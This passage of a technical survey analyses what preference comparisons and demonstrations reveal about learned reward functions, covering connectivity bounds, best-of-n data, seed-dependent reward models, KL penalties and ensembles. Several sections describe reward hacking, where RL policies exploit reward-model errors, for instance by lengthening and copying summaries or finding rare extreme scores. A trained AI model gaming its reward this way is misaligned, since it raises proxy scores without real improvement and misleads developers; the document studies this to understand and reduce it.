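Suppose the hallway also has a locked door to a cellar, and the cellar has an exit to the office. The locked door makes the transition from hallway to cellar impossible. The transition from cellar to office is possible, but unreachable from the hallway. Comparing all possible fragments would determine the reward for moving from the cellar to the office, because a fragment can start in the cellar. Comparing whole routes would determine neither that reward nor the reward for entering the cellar from the hallway.

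Someone then unlocks the door. If leaving the cellar earns 3, the new route has a return of r + 0.9 × 3, where r is the reward for entering the cellar. The robot will prefer this route to the kitchen if r is above 2.9. The comparisons don't determine r, which was harmless while the door was locked, but now the robot's choice of route depends on it.

Skalse and colleagues remark, without an experiment, that if training and deployment have very different reachable states, the learned reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". This remark supports the weak claim from the first section but not the strong one.

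The learned reward may still be right where the data leave it undetermined. Skalse and Abate argue that if the true reward function is probably simple and the learning algorithm prefers simple functions, the learned reward will probably be close to the true one, provided that the data can distinguish well enough among simple functions. This argument requires the true reward function to be simple by the algorithm's measure of simplicity, and the comparisons cannot confirm that for transitions that raters never saw.

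Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods choose an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and then treat it as the true one. They propose minimising the worst loss over all the functions that fit. Suppose the kitchen route's return is 5.6 and the cellar route's could be anything from −10 to 10. The kitchen route is then the safer choice, because always taking it risks a loss of at most 4.4 (10 minus 5.6), while always taking the cellar route risks a loss of up to 15.6. This calculation requires a limit on the rewards, since without one the possible loss has no upper bound.

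### When only the probabilities change

Demonstrations can fail to transfer even if deployment has no new states. Suppose an action leads either to a clean delivery worth 4 or to a spill worth 0, each with probability one half in training. An expert's decision to take the action depends on its average reward, which is 2. Any pair of rewards for these outcomes that averages 2 would lead to the same behaviour, so demonstrations cannot determine which pair is correct.

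In deployment, 90% of deliveries are clean, and the true average reward rises to 3.6. Rewards of −125.5 for a clean delivery and 129.5 for a spill also average 2 in training, but they average −100 in deployment. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities differ, any average reward in deployment is possible under some reward function that fits the training data.

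The theorem allows rewards of any size. If the rewards are bounded, a smaller change in the probability of a clean delivery leaves a narrower range of possible averages. For example, if both rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the learned average in deployment could be anywhere from −4.4 to 8.4. If the probability had risen only to 51%, the range would be 1.84 to 2.16.

A larger change in the environment's dynamics can reverse behaviour even with ordinary rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that is not slippery, the first reward function encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

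This result applies to data that depend on rewards only through Q-functions, such as demonstrations. A Q-function gives the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following some policy, so it averages over outcomes. The result doesn't apply to fragment comparisons, because raters see clean deliveries and spills separately and their choices reveal the reward of each. The problem also doesn't arise if the reward is known to depend only on the state and action, not on the outcome.

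### Do raters judge the outcome or the decision?

All the comparison results so far assume that raters add up rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because the scrape has a negative reward, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second, which has lower regret.

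The regret of a single step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. With the robot's original rewards, going directly to the office has a regret of 5.6 − 5 = 0.6 and entering the kitchen has none. Raters would choose the kitchen 65% of the time if they judged this step by regret, but 5% of the time if they judged it by immediate reward.

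Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the direct route best, so raters who judge by regret would tend to choose it. Their choices therefore reveal the constant shift, which comparisons based on summed rewards do not. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of best policies, even if the raters make no mistakes and the discount factor is unknown.

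Comparisons based on regret reveal less about the rewards. Potential shaping never changes regret. In the gamble with a prize of 11, raters who judge by regret are indifferent between winning and losing, and prefer both to the safe option, because taking the gamble was the right decision. Their comparisons therefore never reveal the separate rewards of winning and losing. Regret can be calculated from a Q-function, so the transfer result for demonstrations also applies to these comparisons.

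Knox and colleagues also used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to collect people's preferences between segments of a delivery game. The game gave 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and learning with the regret model produced policies that fitted human preferences better. The outcomes of actions in this game did not depend on chance, so the experiment did not test how people judge a good decision with an unlucky result.

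A developer may assume that raters compare summed rewards when they actually compare regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a proof that the fitted reward is then equivalent to the optimal advantage function, which is minus the regret of each action. The robot's fitted reward is therefore −0.6 for going directly and 0 for each step of the kitchen route. With the original discount factor, the best policy under these rewards is still correct. With γ at 0.5, the direct route has the higher true return, 5 against 4, but the kitchen route still has the higher fitted return.

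## A linear reward model on language-model features: how scores reach unseen answers

Raters' choices can affect the score of an unseen answer, like F in the six-answer example, through features that it shares with answers they compared. The simplest reward model of this kind is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that the base model computes from the prompt and the answer. The features stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights w. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall and compares it to sports analysis. An analyst can learn from other teams' results how much composition or funding matters, then use this to rate a new team before its first match.

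### What comparisons reveal about the weights

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = w · δ, where δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)

Comparisons therefore constrain w only along the feature differences δ that occur in the data. If scaling and adding those differences can produce any list of d numbers, unlimited comparisons determine every weight. If not, some change to w leaves every choice probability unchanged.

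Suppose there are three features: accuracy, length, and whether the answer is in verse. In every training pair, the better answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and both answers are in verse or neither is. The better answer wins 80% of the time. Every δ is then (1, 1, 0), and the data determine one number:

w₁ + w₂ = log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386

A new answer that is one unit less accurate and two units longer than a reference answer scores −w₁ + 2w₂ relative to it. All the weights in this table fit the raters' choices perfectly.

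| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Score relative to the reference | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | −1.386 | 20% |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 67% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 2.773 | 94% |

If weights can be negative, any probability between 0 and 1 is possible.

The new difference splits into two parts, (−1, 2, 0) = ½(1, 1, 0) + (−1.5, 1.5, 0). The data determine the first part's contribution, which is half of 1.386. The second part contributes 1.5(w₂ − w₁), which the data do not constrain.

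Other predictions about unseen answers are fully determined. An answer two units more accurate and two units longer than the reference must score 2.773 higher, and so win 94% of the time, even if no rater has seen such a large gap or a similar prompt. The answer is off-support, but the weak claim from the first section fails for it because the linear assumption extrapolates from the raters' choices to this answer. That assumption may be wrong. If raters stopped caring about accuracy beyond some level, comparisons of one-unit gaps might never reveal it.

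Features also make gaps in the data easier to fill. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers that differ by one unit in length, and they prefer the longer one 40% of the time. Then w₂ = −0.405 and w₁ = 1.792, and the predicted chance for the new answer drops to 7%. These comparisons determine the weight on length for every prompt.

Nothing in the example constrains w₃. If a policy can answer the same prompt in verse or in prose, the reward model's ranking of the two answers depends on this unconstrained weight. Comparing a verse answer to one prompt with a prose answer to another could constrain it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* tested comparisons across prompts, using reward models in place of raters, and found that these comparisons helped most when answers to the same prompt were too similar.

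### Why gradient descent splits the weight equally

For a pair in which the winner's features minus the loser's are δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(w · δ)) δ

In the example, δ is (1, 1, 0) when the better answer wins and (−1, −1, 0) when it loses. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and leaves w₃ unchanged. Training that starts from zero ends at (0.693, 0.693, 0), the middle row of the table. With this equal split, the undetermined part of the new difference contributes nothing to the score.

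The prediction depends on the starting weights. If training starts from (1, 0, 0.5), the first two weights stay 1 apart, and training ends at (1.193, 0.193, 0.5). The new answer's predicted chance of winning is then 31%. In general, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the best-fitting weights closest to where it started.

Whether gradient descent moves the weights equally also depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the base model represents length twice as strongly, so that one extra unit of length raises φ₂ by 2. The reward model can still represent the same scoring functions, because halving w₂ cancels the change. But δ is now (1, 2, 0), so gradient descent from zero moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁ and ends at (0.277, 0.555, 0). The new answer's difference becomes (−1, 4, 0), and its predicted win rate rises from 67% to 87%. With Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each weight's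 step to the size of its past gradients, w₁ and w₂ would again move equally, and the predicted win rate would be 80%.

The raters made the same choices in all these cases. Those choices showed that accuracy and length together are good, but the base model's scaling and the optimiser determined how the credit was divided between them. This is one way a base model can influence off-support scores even if it encodes no preference among the answers. When features occur together, the one the base model represents more strongly gets more of the credit.

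### Training the features as well

For most reward models, training also changes the base model's internal layers, so φ changes along with w. To extend the example, suppose the third feature is verse + θ × length, where θ is a trainable parameter that starts at zero, and w starts at (0, 0, 0.5). At first, the third feature measures only verse. Raising θ would raise the scores of longer answers, which usually win, so gradient descent raises it. Once θ is above zero, the third feature differs within training pairs, and w₃ starts to change too.

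With small steps, training ends with w₁ and w₂ at about 0.60, w₃ at 0.59 and θ at 0.32. Length now affects the score through both its own feature and the third, with a total weight of 0.79. The new answer's predicted chance of winning is 73%, up from 67% with frozen features. The reward for verse has also risen from 0.50 to 0.59, although verse never varied within a compared pair. Training the features can move a weight that the comparisons don't constrain, which would have kept its initial value if the features were frozen. The direction of this drift depends on how the network shares its parameters.

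A trainable φ also allows more functions, so the data determine less. Even the prediction for the answer two units better on both counts is no longer certain, because the network could learn features that fit every one-unit gap but flatten out beyond that.

### Connectivity and the error bound

Real features are rarely tied together as perfectly as accuracy and length are here. More often two of them nearly always move together, and the data determine the weights in principle but constrain some combinations very weakly. Connectivity, the measure from Pukdee and colleagues introduced in the first section, captures this. As a formula, it is

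λ_conn = the minimum over f and g in H of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

H is the set of scoring functions the network can represent, and Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to two compared answers. Var is the variance over test answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

For a linear model, f − g is also a weighted sum of the features, and connectivity is determined by the weights v that the compared pairs constrain least. Pukdee and colleagues show that it equals the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences. In the original example, v = (1, −1, 0) makes the numerator zero, and therefore connectivity zero, because moving weight from length to accuracy doesn't change the score difference within any training pair.

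Suppose instead that 10% of the training pairs differ by one unit in length alone. Suppose also that accuracy and length vary independently in the test answers, each with a variance of 1, and that verse does not vary. Connectivity is then 0.049, but it falls to 0.005 if only 1% of pairs differ in length alone. The weights are identifiable in both cases, but far less securely at 1%.

Connectivity enters the error bound as a divisor:

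mean squared error of score differences on test pairs ≤ constant × C / λ_conn

C falls as the number of comparisons grows, and it rises as the set of functions H becomes more flexible. Halving connectivity doubles the permitted error, and at zero connectivity the bound places no limit on the error. The bound assumes that the raters' true scores belong to H. If they don't, some further error remains no matter how many comparisons there are.

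A wrong score matters for ranking only if the error exceeds the true gap between two answers, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. This gives a second bound, for any threshold k above zero:

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − constant × C / (k² λ_conn)

The bounds are useful for showing which properties of a dataset matter, but neither is a realistic forecast. If scores can range from −5 to 5, for instance, C contains a factor of about 22,000.

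Connectivity also describes the worst case, but the true scores may not lie in the worst direction. In an experiment with 16 synthetic items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the rejected answers. Connectivity was about 3.3 under uniform sampling, 0.03 when they strongly favoured low-scoring answers and 0.006 when they strongly favoured high-scoring ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

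### Four preference datasets, one test set

Pukdee and colleagues then applied the measure to real preference data. They froze Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a linear layer on its features with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP uses votes on Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested every model on UltraFeedback prompts, after a separate reward model had relabelled the test pairs, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

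| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The accuracies are good evidence for extrapolation. Guessing would give 50%. Training on UltraFeedback itself raises accuracy 32 points above that, and training on HH-RLHF, which has different prompts and raters, raises it 24 points, three quarters as much. Training on SHP gives nearly nine tenths of the UltraFeedback gain.

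This benefit depends on the raters' choices as well as the base model. If a linear layer starts from zero, reversing every choice in the training data reverses the sign of every weight, and 74% accuracy becomes 26%. The choices determine which end of each direction in the feature space counts as good, while the base model determines which unseen answers lie towards that end.

The explanation based on margin and connectivity is less certain. SHP does better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits its higher connectivity, and UltraFeedback does better than SHP despite its lower connectivity, which fits its larger margins. But two quantities can explain almost any ranking of four datasets, and these datasets also differ in their raters and label noise. PKU-SafeRLHF also does no worse than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

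The connectivity values are also puzzling. For this test, Pukdee and colleagues used a version of the measure that equals 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution. UltraFeedback's training pairs should score close to 1 on UltraFeedback's own prompts, but they score 0.0009. A likely reason is the small sample. The model has 4,096 features, so 10,000 pairs provide only about 2.5 comparisons per weight, and the worst-covered direction will be poorly covered wherever the pairs come from.

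Relabelling put all four models on a common standard, but their accuracies now measure agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, not with people. As its name indicates, that reward model comes from the same Llama family as the frozen features. If both are biased towards long answers, for example, a linear layer that rewards length will look accurate whether or not raters prefer long answers. The shared origin may also make the reward model's labels unusually easy to predict from a weighted sum of these features. Relabelling with a reward model from another family, or with people, would show how much the shared origin affects the accuracies.

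The test answers are also ordinary ones, not selected for high scores under the models being tested. A model with an average accuracy of 74% could still make serious errors in directions that the training pairs barely cover, and a policy that searches for high scores could find those directions.

Training the features would not raise these connectivity values because, as Pukdee and colleagues point out, a larger set of functions can only lower the minimum. They therefore suggest using the linear value as a check that takes little compute. If it is poor, a fully trained network that includes the linear models as special cases can do no better.

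### What convergence guarantees assume

Several theorems show that neural reward models converge to the raters' true scores as data accumulate. These results depend on coverage much as the linear model does.

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*), Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) study a neural network that takes fixed features as input. If the true score is a smooth function of those features and raters are rarely almost unanimous, the error in predicted choice probabilities goes to zero. The error in score differences also goes to zero, but only "in a large subset of the embedding space". The theorem averages errors over the distribution that supplied the comparisons, so the excluded subset can contain whatever raters seldom or never compared.

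The guaranteed rate is also very slow when there are many features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as the number of comparisons raised to the power −(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d), where d is the number of features, β measures the smoothness of the true score and α measures how rare near-unanimous pairs are. With α = 1, β = 2 and 4,096 features, the exponent is about −0.001, so halving the bound would take roughly 10³⁰⁸ times as many comparisons. Reward models learn faster than that. The theorem does not explain why, but one possible reason is that the true score depends on far fewer than 4,096 combinations of features.

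Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare answers with fairly similar scores. The advice to seek large margins serves a different aim, because a large margin makes it easy to get the order right. Close contests are better for estimating the size of a gap, because the error in the gap is roughly the error in the probability p divided by p(1 − p). This division multiplies the error by 4 for an evenly matched pair and by about 100 for a pair that splits 99 to 1.

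Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, explicitly assume coverage. Every prompt has the same finite list of possible answers, and the comparison graph on those answers must have a λ₂, which measures how well connected the graph is, above a fixed positive threshold. Their error bound is inversely proportional to that threshold. They stress that, unlike in ordinary regression and classification, a loss close to its minimum in paired comparisons does not by itself imply that the learned scores are close to the true ones.

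A fixed list of answers, each compared often enough, suits a recommendation system better than a language model, which keeps producing answers that are not on any list. Luo and colleagues also ran their experiments with only two possible answers, so the comparison graph is a single edge. Those experiments test the effects of network size and noisy choices, but not of missing comparisons.

### Best-of-n data: wider margins, lower connectivity

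Developers can influence both margin and connectivity through their choice of pairs. A common method is to sample n answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and record it as preferred over either the worst answer or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes how this method affects the learned scores.

They begin with a simplified version in which the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample. The ideal scores then rank answers exactly as the judge does, but the gaps grow with n. Let F(y) be the proportion of sampled answers that the judge rates no higher than y. The gap between answers y and y′ is

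n × log(F(y) / F(y′)) + a term that stays bounded as n grows

If each individual answer is rare, every extra candidate widens the learned reward gap between an answer at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median by about log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The reward model's predicted probability that the better answer wins is 64% with two candidates, 85% with four and over 99.9% with sixteen. The judge is the same throughout, so the size of a learned gap partly reflects the sampling procedure and is a poor guide to how strongly anyone prefers one answer to the other.

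In the versions developers use, the recorded winner is always the answer the judge rates higher. Every pair is therefore unanimous, and unrestricted scores would grow without limit. With bounded scores, the results approach those of the simplified version as n grows.

Connectivity, by contrast, tends to fall as the number of candidates, n, grows. If the chosen answer is the best of two candidates and the rejected answer is drawn independently, about one pair in eight consists of two answers from the bottom half of the quality range. With sixteen candidates, only about one in 131,000 does. As n increases, the comparison graph approaches a star with the best answer at the centre. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of the batch, the graph approaches a single edge between the best answer and the worst, which leaves the scores of the answers in between nearly unconstrained.

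The theory is less definite than this picture suggests, because for the simplified version the lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with n, but the upper bound contains a term that does not shrink. The effect also depends on which answers matter at test time. When the rejected answer is drawn independently, the share of pairs with both answers in the top tenth rises from about 2% with two candidates to about 8% with sixteen. A larger n might therefore improve coverage for a developer who needs fine distinctions among good answers. Pairing the best answer with the worst lowers this share as n grows, since both are in the top tenth only if the whole batch is.

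On synthetic data with a uniform test distribution, Pukdee and colleagues found the expected trade-off. A larger n gave better accuracy with few training pairs, but from 8,192 pairs onwards n = 2 matched or beat the larger values. With 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8.

The reversal did not appear on real prompts. Pukdee and colleagues generated answers to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a Skywork reward model as the judge. Connectivity fell as n rose, but a larger n was never worse within the range they tested. Accuracy was the same with 2,048 pairs at n = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at n = 2, though the n = 16 pairs required twice as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible answers.

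Changing the pool of candidates can also help. The formula for the gap implies that two answers are further apart when more of the sampled answers fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, Pukdee and colleagues raised accuracy by adding low-scoring candidates and lowered it substantially by adding high-scoring ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, adding high-scoring candidates also lowered accuracy, apparently because the pool then contained too few plausible but wrong solutions.

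## Reward models from five pretraining runs: agreement on test data, disagreement under optimisation

Pukdee and colleagues tested their linear reward models on ordinary answers, but in use a reward model often scores answers that a search has selected for their high scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this case in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using reward models that shared their training data and architecture and differed only in their random seeds. The models are small and old by current standards, but the design separates the effect of the pretraining run from the effects of the raters, the corpus and the architecture.

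### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch at three sizes: 220 million parameters (base), 770 million (large) and 3 billion (XL). They pretrained five models at each size on the same corpus of web text, each with a different random seed. The seed determined the starting parameters and which part of the corpus the model read, since no run got through all of it. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

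There were three tasks. TL;DR uses raters' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpfulness uses comparisons of replies from a digital assistant. XSum/NLI is about whether a news summary is faithful to its article. Its reward models learned from single labels, each recording whether one text follows from another, rather than from comparisons, so the results about what comparisons can identify don't apply to it.

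For the two comparison tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This fixes the free function C(x). If each model had a different C(x), the median or minimum of their scores would be meaningless.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The seed made almost no difference to accuracy on held-out test data. The 25 XL models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points respectively.

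Two reward models that are each right on 71% of pairs could still disagree on as many as 57% of them. Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement by sampling summaries from a policy and checking which one each reward model ranked first. XL models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of two summaries 78% of the time, but on the best of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Models from the same pretraining run agreed on 57% of these best-of-16 choices. Two models from different runs picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time on both comparison tasks and at all three model sizes.

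The scores suggest that this matters somewhat, whereas it might not if the top few answers were equally good. The table shows the average score of the summary that an XL model ranks first out of n, according to that model and to others.

| n | The ranking model | Others from the same pretraining run | Models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
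| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Choosing the best of 64 summaries gains 2.21 points over taking one at random, as scored by the model that ranked them. The gain is 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. The figure for other runs stays at about 76% for any number of summaries from 2 to 64. This suggests that the models already disagreed about ordinary samples, and that choosing from more summaries only makes the result depend more on the scores they disagree about. Larger models did not agree better across runs, as the figure with 64 summaries was 80% for base models and 74% for large ones.

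Eisenstein and colleagues describe the reward models as underspecified, meaning that the training procedure gives reliable performance on held-out data from the training distribution but variable performance on other data. Underspecification is broader than a failure of identifiability. Reward models from two seeds may score an answer differently because no amount of similar data would determine its score, or because there were too few comparisons (about 22,000 for Helpfulness). The experiment cannot separate these causes because it did not vary the amount of data.

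Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR, sampled five summaries per validation prompt every 2,000 steps, and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the penalty for diverging from the reference policy was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs of reward models from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run. Part of the fall may have occurred because a trained policy's five summaries probably resemble one another more, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently.

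### What a change of seed can show

The results support the weak claim from the first section, that raters' choices do not determine off-support scores. All 25 models had the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same comparisons, yet their scores diverged. The results also show that the pretraining run still affects the scores after this fine-tuning.

Changing the pretraining seed cannot establish the strong claim that off-support scores express the base model's values. The five base models learned from samples of one corpus, so there is little reason to expect only some of them to favour formal language, for example. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test for such tendencies.

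Changing the seed also cannot reveal anything that all five runs share. If the corpus led every model to overrate confident answers, the models would agree about those answers, and the agreement would look like something learned from the raters. The 76% figure therefore does not mean that 76% of the scores comes from the raters and 24% from the base model. Measuring the influence of a corpus requires base models trained on different corpora, such as those from different model families.

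Researchers no longer have to pretrain their own models to repeat this kind of experiment. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses several existing model families whose members differ only in seed, including Pythia and DataDecide, and groups these separately from models that differ in training recipe or architecture.

### Why a search finds overestimated answers

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true value plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Good answers have a true value of 0, and raters have compared many of them, so the error has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Bad answers have a true value of −1, but the comparisons barely constrain their scores, so the error has a standard deviation of 1.

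The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The expected top score is therefore 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 among 16 good answers and −1 + 1.77 = 0.77 among 16 bad ones, so the top-scoring bad answer scores higher on average than the top-scoring good one.

If half the sampled answers are good and half are bad, a larger sample makes the outcome worse.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the top-scoring answer is bad | Average true value of that answer |
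|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | −0.16 |
| 8 | 39% | −0.39 |
| 32 | 77% | −0.77 |

Choosing an answer at random would give an average true value of −0.5. Choosing with the reward model easily beats this when there are two answers but does worse when there are 32. The model's errors are not biased towards bad answers on average, so the overestimate comes entirely from selecting the answer with the highest score.

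*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces this effect, the optimizer's curse, to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006 and by Harrison and March in 1984. For n equally good items, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the selected item's expected overestimate as the standard deviation of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log n) as the upper limit of that maximum, so squaring the number of answers raises the limit by only 41%, while doubling the size of the errors doubles the overestimate. The size of the errors therefore matters more than the number of answers, and a search tends to end among the answers whose scores the data constrain least.

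A real network's errors are not independent. A reward model that overrates one answer written in verse will probably overrate other verse answers too. Reinforcement learning can then do more damage than best-of-n, because it can make the policy reply to every prompt in verse.

### What the penalty for leaving the reference policy repairs

Under the usual objective, where β is the penalty's weight, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β). If a strange answer is a million times less likely than a normal one under the reference policy, it needs a score advantage of 13.8β to become equally likely after training. That is 13.8 points if β is 1 but 0.69 points if β is 0.05, and an overestimate of 0.69 points may be easy to find.

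Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on Helpfulness with several values of β. The table gives results for the smallest reward models, used alone and in ensembles that average five models' scores. A larger T5 model, XXL, fine-tuned on the same comparisons, scored the policies' answers.

| β | Single reward model | Average of five fine-tuning seeds | Average of five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
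| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, weakening the penalty improves the answers at first and then makes them much worse. This is reward hacking, or over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score but the answers stop improving or get worse. A strong enough penalty prevents the collapse but also prevents some improvement. Larger reward models also prevented most of the collapse. With a single XL model, the evaluator's score fell only from 2.32 at β = 0.025 to 2.25 at β = 0.01.

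A basic limitation of the penalty is that it measures distance from the reference policy, not from the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the compared answers usually come from other models. The Helpfulness comparisons used replies from a 52-billion-parameter model, while the policy was much smaller. If the reference policy often produces a kind of answer that raters never compared, the penalty does little to discourage it. But it does discourage answers that raters compared thoroughly and liked if the reference policy rarely produces them.

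Some newer methods try to correct this mismatch. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) steers training away from unsupported responses instead of penalising all movement. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) confirms that the usual penalty greatly helps with an ordinary reward model. But with a reward model designed to give cautious scores, it found high-quality policies far from the reference policy, which a strong penalty would have ruled out.

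A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.5 for n = 32. In the example above, that was enough for best-of-n to do worse than a random choice.

Rare but enormous errors can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose an answer has a score of 10,000 and a reference probability of one in a million. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand replies, and otherwise replies as before, raises its average score by about 10 with a divergence of only about 0.006. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence and no real improvement.

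Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the policy's true value grow without bound. The scores they sampled from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but they consider independence less plausible. It fails in the example with good and bad answers, where the worse answers have the larger errors.

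### Ensembles, and the errors that their members share

Reward models from different seeds make partly different errors, so averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They measured how often the XXL evaluator scored the selected answer above an answer from the original policy.

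| Choice made by | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single XL reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining runs, averaged | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles across pretraining runs did best here and, by a much wider margin, in the reinforcement learning results above. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum, and the average minus the standard deviation, but the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

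The XXL evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking than the XXL evaluator's ratings did, which suggests that the XXL scores in these tables are somewhat too high. Both evaluators were language models, and no human raters judged the final answers.

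*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why sharing a pretraining run weakens an ensemble. Suppose half of all pretraining runs lead to reward models that overrate a certain answer 90% of the time, and the other half lead to reward models that overrate it 10% of the time. Five reward models from five separate runs will all overrate the answer about 3% of the time. Five from the same run will all do so about 30% of the time, because that run may be one of those with the 90% rate. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot fix an error that comes from the pretraining run.

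Separate pretraining runs do not make errors independent either. If J reward models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five uncorrelated models, the variance of the average score is 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to estimate that the four reward models in its tests were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In the paper's separate test on 120 school maths problems, choosing answers with five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points. No cleverer way of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average.

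*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gave a more optimistic account of ensembles, based on experiments that used a large reward model in place of human raters. Eisenstein and colleagues used real raters' choices and found five changes in the policies' answers that ensembles did not prevent, even when the members came from different pretraining runs.

On TL;DR, summaries roughly doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and the reward models extended these preferences far beyond the summaries that raters had seen. This is evidence against the strong claim, because in these two cases the direction of the off-support error came from the raters' choices.

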